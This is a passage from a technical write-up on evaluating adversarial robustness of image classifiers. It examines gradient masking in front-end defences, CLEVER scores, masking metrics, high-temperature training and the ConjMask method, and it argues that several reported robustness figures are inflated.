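| Attack | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | not reported alone |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% |
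| Gradient attacks for random defences, then Square Attack | not tested | 70% |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | 0% | 3% |

The attack in the last row computes the gradient as if the front end were absent. This works because the front end returns almost the same image it receives.

Logit scaling can't explain these results, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks include DLR and FAB, which give the same result at any scale. When Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients of a larger network, they found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient entries were smaller than 0.01, with or without the front end.

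The losses can agree closely even when the network is not robust. On a classifier with mild adversarial training, APGD on cross-entropy left 92.6% accuracy, and adding targeted DLR and FAB lowered this only to 92.4%. An evaluator who compared only these results would conclude that the network was highly robust, but adversarial images made on the same classifier without its front end reduced accuracy to 15.2%.

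Boytsov and colleagues attribute the effect to gradient masking but don't explain how the front end causes it. One possibility is that the front end adds a tiny correction that changes very quickly with the pixel value. For example, it might turn a pixel value x into x + 0.001 sin(5000x). This moves the pixel by at most about a quarter of a brightness step, but the slope is 1 + 5 cos(5000x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative for about 44% of pixel values. PGD would then often move pixels the wrong way, and multiplying the logits by a constant would not change that. The gradient trace is consistent with this, since its most extreme entries were 10 to 100 times larger with the front end.

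The general masking tests expose the single network. Gradient attacks leave its accuracy above zero even at ε = 1, while Square Attack reduces it to 1%, so the complete AutoAttack would have revealed the weakness. The random ensemble is harder to test because its scores change from query to query, which interferes with Square Attack. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning that recommends a version containing only gradient attacks. An ensemble built on mildly adversarially trained classifiers kept 90.8% accuracy under that version followed by Square Attack, but only 18.2% when the attacker bypassed the front ends.

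Randomness alone did not stop the attacks. Without front ends, ordinary PGD reduced the ResNet-18 ensemble to 2% accuracy. An attacker therefore has to examine how a defence works, even after a standard set of attacks has failed.

### CLEVER depends on the same gradients

CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, is meant to be independent of any particular attack. It samples random points near an image, measures the gradient's size at each, and uses the largest values to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a distance within which the decision should not change.

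Goodfellow showed that gradient masking can also make CLEVER overestimate robustness. The earlier staircase function, which rounds every pixel, makes the gradient zero at almost every sampled point, so CLEVER gives the network the high robustness score of a constant function. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow's example also works if steep ramps replace the jumps, as long as the ramps are narrow enough for random samples to miss them. 1,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image contain about three million pixel values, each of which could land on a ramp. If ramps cover one part in 100 million of the pixel range, the chance that every value misses them is about 97%.

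Goodfellow adds that a computer can't strictly satisfy CLEVER's assumptions, because rounding makes every non-constant function change in jumps. Saturated neurons can have the same effect as the staircase when their slopes round to zero. CLEVER gives no warning in either case, so a user can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

If CLEVER is computed from logits, α cancels, as in the margin guarantees, so logit scaling doesn't change the score. If it is computed from probabilities, scaling can make the gradients underflow and inflate the score. In the earlier two-logit example with α = 100, the boundary is 2 units from x = 0, but the logit margin is at least 300 everywhere within 0.5 of that point. The 32-bit gradients sampled there are all zero, so the estimated distance to the boundary is infinite.

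### Measuring masking directly

Gomes proposed measuring the degree of gradient masking instead of answering yes or no, tested five metrics on 25 networks, and recommends two of them. The first is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from FGSM and from a ten-step PGD attack. A value near 1 means the gradient at the original image already points in a good direction. If both attacks move every pixel by the full ε, a similarity of 0.72 means they move 86% of the pixels in the same direction, while 0.07 means they do so for 53%, barely more than chance. The second metric, PGD collinearity, compares the perturbations after consecutive PGD steps to measure how much the attack changes direction.

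| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0% |
| FGSM training, ε = 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0% |
| PGD training, ε = 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 | 39.0% |
| GAIRAT | 0.68 | 0.56 | 58.5% |

Both metrics correlate well with the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks, and they take much less compute than AutoAttack. But the ordinary ResNet-18 scores as badly as the network trained on FGSM examples, even though PGD breaks it completely. A low score therefore indicates a strongly curved loss surface, which may not stop a many-step attack. Gomes recommends comparing scores only within one architecture, using a network known to be robust as a reference.

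The GAIRAT row shows the opposite problem, because its scores look normal even though its accuracy was 8 points lower under AutoAttack (58.5%) than under PGD (66.5%). This network was probably the version trained with 500,000 extra images, so the row doesn't show how GAIRAT would score without them.

Neither recommended metric is designed to detect bad scaling. Both compare attacks on the same cross-entropy loss, so they can give good scores when every step follows the same misleading gradient. If the gradient is zero, the FGSM perturbation has no direction and the cosine is undefined. Gomes's gradient-size metric would be misleading, because large gradients count as a sign of masking, but enlarged logits make the gradients on correctly classified images vanish.

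### Does training at a higher temperature make image classifiers robust?

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* reports very high accuracy under PGD for image classifiers trained at high temperatures. Raina and colleagues made a related but more modest claim for text. The image networks divide their logits by T only during training, while classification and the attacks use T = 1. The attacks were 20-step PGD and Carlini–Wagner, both with ε = 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

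| Training temperature | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Returning to T = 1 made the gradients vanish in defensive distillation, and Katzir and Elovici's single-network version used the same procedure. This is a reason to doubt the paper's argument that using T = 1 for the attack means that "attack gradients are not attenuated".

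The sudden jump between T = 10 and T = 30 is consistent with underflow. If an ordinary network has a margin of 8 and the logits grow in proportion to T, the margin is 80 at T = 10, just below the range where 32-bit gradients become zero, and 240 at T = 30, far above it. The paper also plots logits before and after PGD. For high training temperatures they are nearly identical, as they would be if the attack had hardly changed the image.

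The paper offers a different explanation. It finds that high-temperature training places an image's features at similar distances from all the wrong classes, so no wrong class is a clear target for the attack. But returning to T = 1 magnifies small differences. If the logits of two wrong classes differ by 0.1 after division by T = 100, they differ by 10 during the attack, and the higher-scoring class gets about 22,000 times the other's weight.

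The Carlini–Wagner results show that the PGD accuracies are far too high. At T = 100, PGD left 94.29% accuracy and Carlini–Wagner left 37.32%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 57% of the test images. The Carlini–Wagner figure isn't reliable either. On the undefended network, trained at T = 1, the same attack left 19.19% accuracy while PGD left none, so it missed adversarial examples that PGD found.

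The paper gives no results for a scale-invariant attack such as DLR or FAB. It argues that these attacks are not truly untargeted because they choose a class to aim for, and it concedes that the networks have no robustness against targeted attacks. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks doesn't matter for robustness, because any misclassified image within ε of the original counts as a successful attack.

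It is still unclear whether high-temperature training produces any real adversarial robustness. One could first divide the trained networks' logits by their training temperature and run PGD again, which would take little compute. AutoAttack would be a stronger test. The paper also reports small accuracy gains on images with ordinary damage, such as noise or blur, from 72.53% at T = 1 to 74.93% at T = 30. Vanishing gradients can't explain these gains because no attack was involved.

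Another experiment combined the temperature with adversarial training, dividing the logits by T only in the loss for unaltered images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70. This gain is more plausible because the loss for adversarial images still used T = 1, which should keep the logits at a moderate scale. But a high T also reduces the influence of unaltered images on training, so the gain may come from training mostly on adversarial ones. The size of the gain is also uncertain because only PGD results are available.

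### The neural uncertainty principle

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, report an even larger disagreement between attacks. They adapt an inequality from quantum mechanics to argue that a classifier can't have both an arbitrarily sharp decision boundary and low sensitivity everywhere. To test the idea, they developed a training method called ConjMask, which works as follows:

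1. Start from a trained network and select training images that it gets wrong or classifies with less than 20% confidence.
2. Find the pixels where the product of the image and its cross-entropy gradient is largest, after normalising both.
3. Blend those pixels with random noise and train on the result.

A second version adds a penalty on the variance of the logits (LogitReg) and a term that compares the network's output with its output for a uniform image. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. None of the ConjMask networks had adversarial training.

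| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ConjMask with LogitReg | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap between 77.02% and 1.28% as a sign that robustness depends on the attack's objective. In their view, ConjMask changes how the cross-entropy gradient relates to the image, while DLR exploits a different weakness. They present ConjMask as a test of their theory, not a complete defence, and state that the deployed network has no mechanism for obfuscating gradients.

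A network's robustness doesn't depend on which loss an attacker uses. The DLR attack found adversarial examples for nearly every image, so the ConjMask network's true robust accuracy is at most 1.28%. The cross-entropy result is about 76 points too high, which makes this a clear case of gradient masking, even if nobody intended it.

Enlarged logits are a plausible cause. ConjMask continues training a network that already classifies most of its training images correctly, which gives the logits more time to grow. LogitReg should counteract this, because multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies its penalty by 100. Adding it cut accuracy under the cross-entropy version of APGD by more than half. But the training with LogitReg also differed in another way, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of logit scale. The main text reports no α sweep. If dividing the ConjMask network's logits by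 a constant brought its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack close to 1%, scale would be the main cause. Otherwise, the training must have distorted the gradient in some other way.

The second version seems to have some real robustness, but less than its DLR result suggests. Its accuracy is at most 36.92%, the lowest figure in its row, compared with 42.27% for TRADES. Its accuracy under PGD and APGD also differs by 26 points, although both attacks use the same cross-entropy loss, so the attack's step size still matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues used the two APGD attacks as separate stress tests and did not claim a full AutoAttack evaluation, so the true figure could be even lower.

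The logit scale may also affect the paper's main measurement, the absolute cosine between an image and its cross-entropy gradient. During training, this cosine fell towards zero for correctly classified images but stayed higher for misclassified ones. Zhang and colleagues say that the gradient's size can't cause this trend because a cosine doesn't depend on scale. But their program adds 10⁻⁸ to the gradient's length before dividing by it, so if a gradient is only 10⁻¹⁰ long, the computed cosine is about 1% of the true one. As growing margins shrink the gradient during training, the measured value could therefore fall even if the gradient's direction never changed. Recomputing the cosine with the gradient of the margin, which doesn't vanish at large margins, would show how much of the decline comes from a change in direction.
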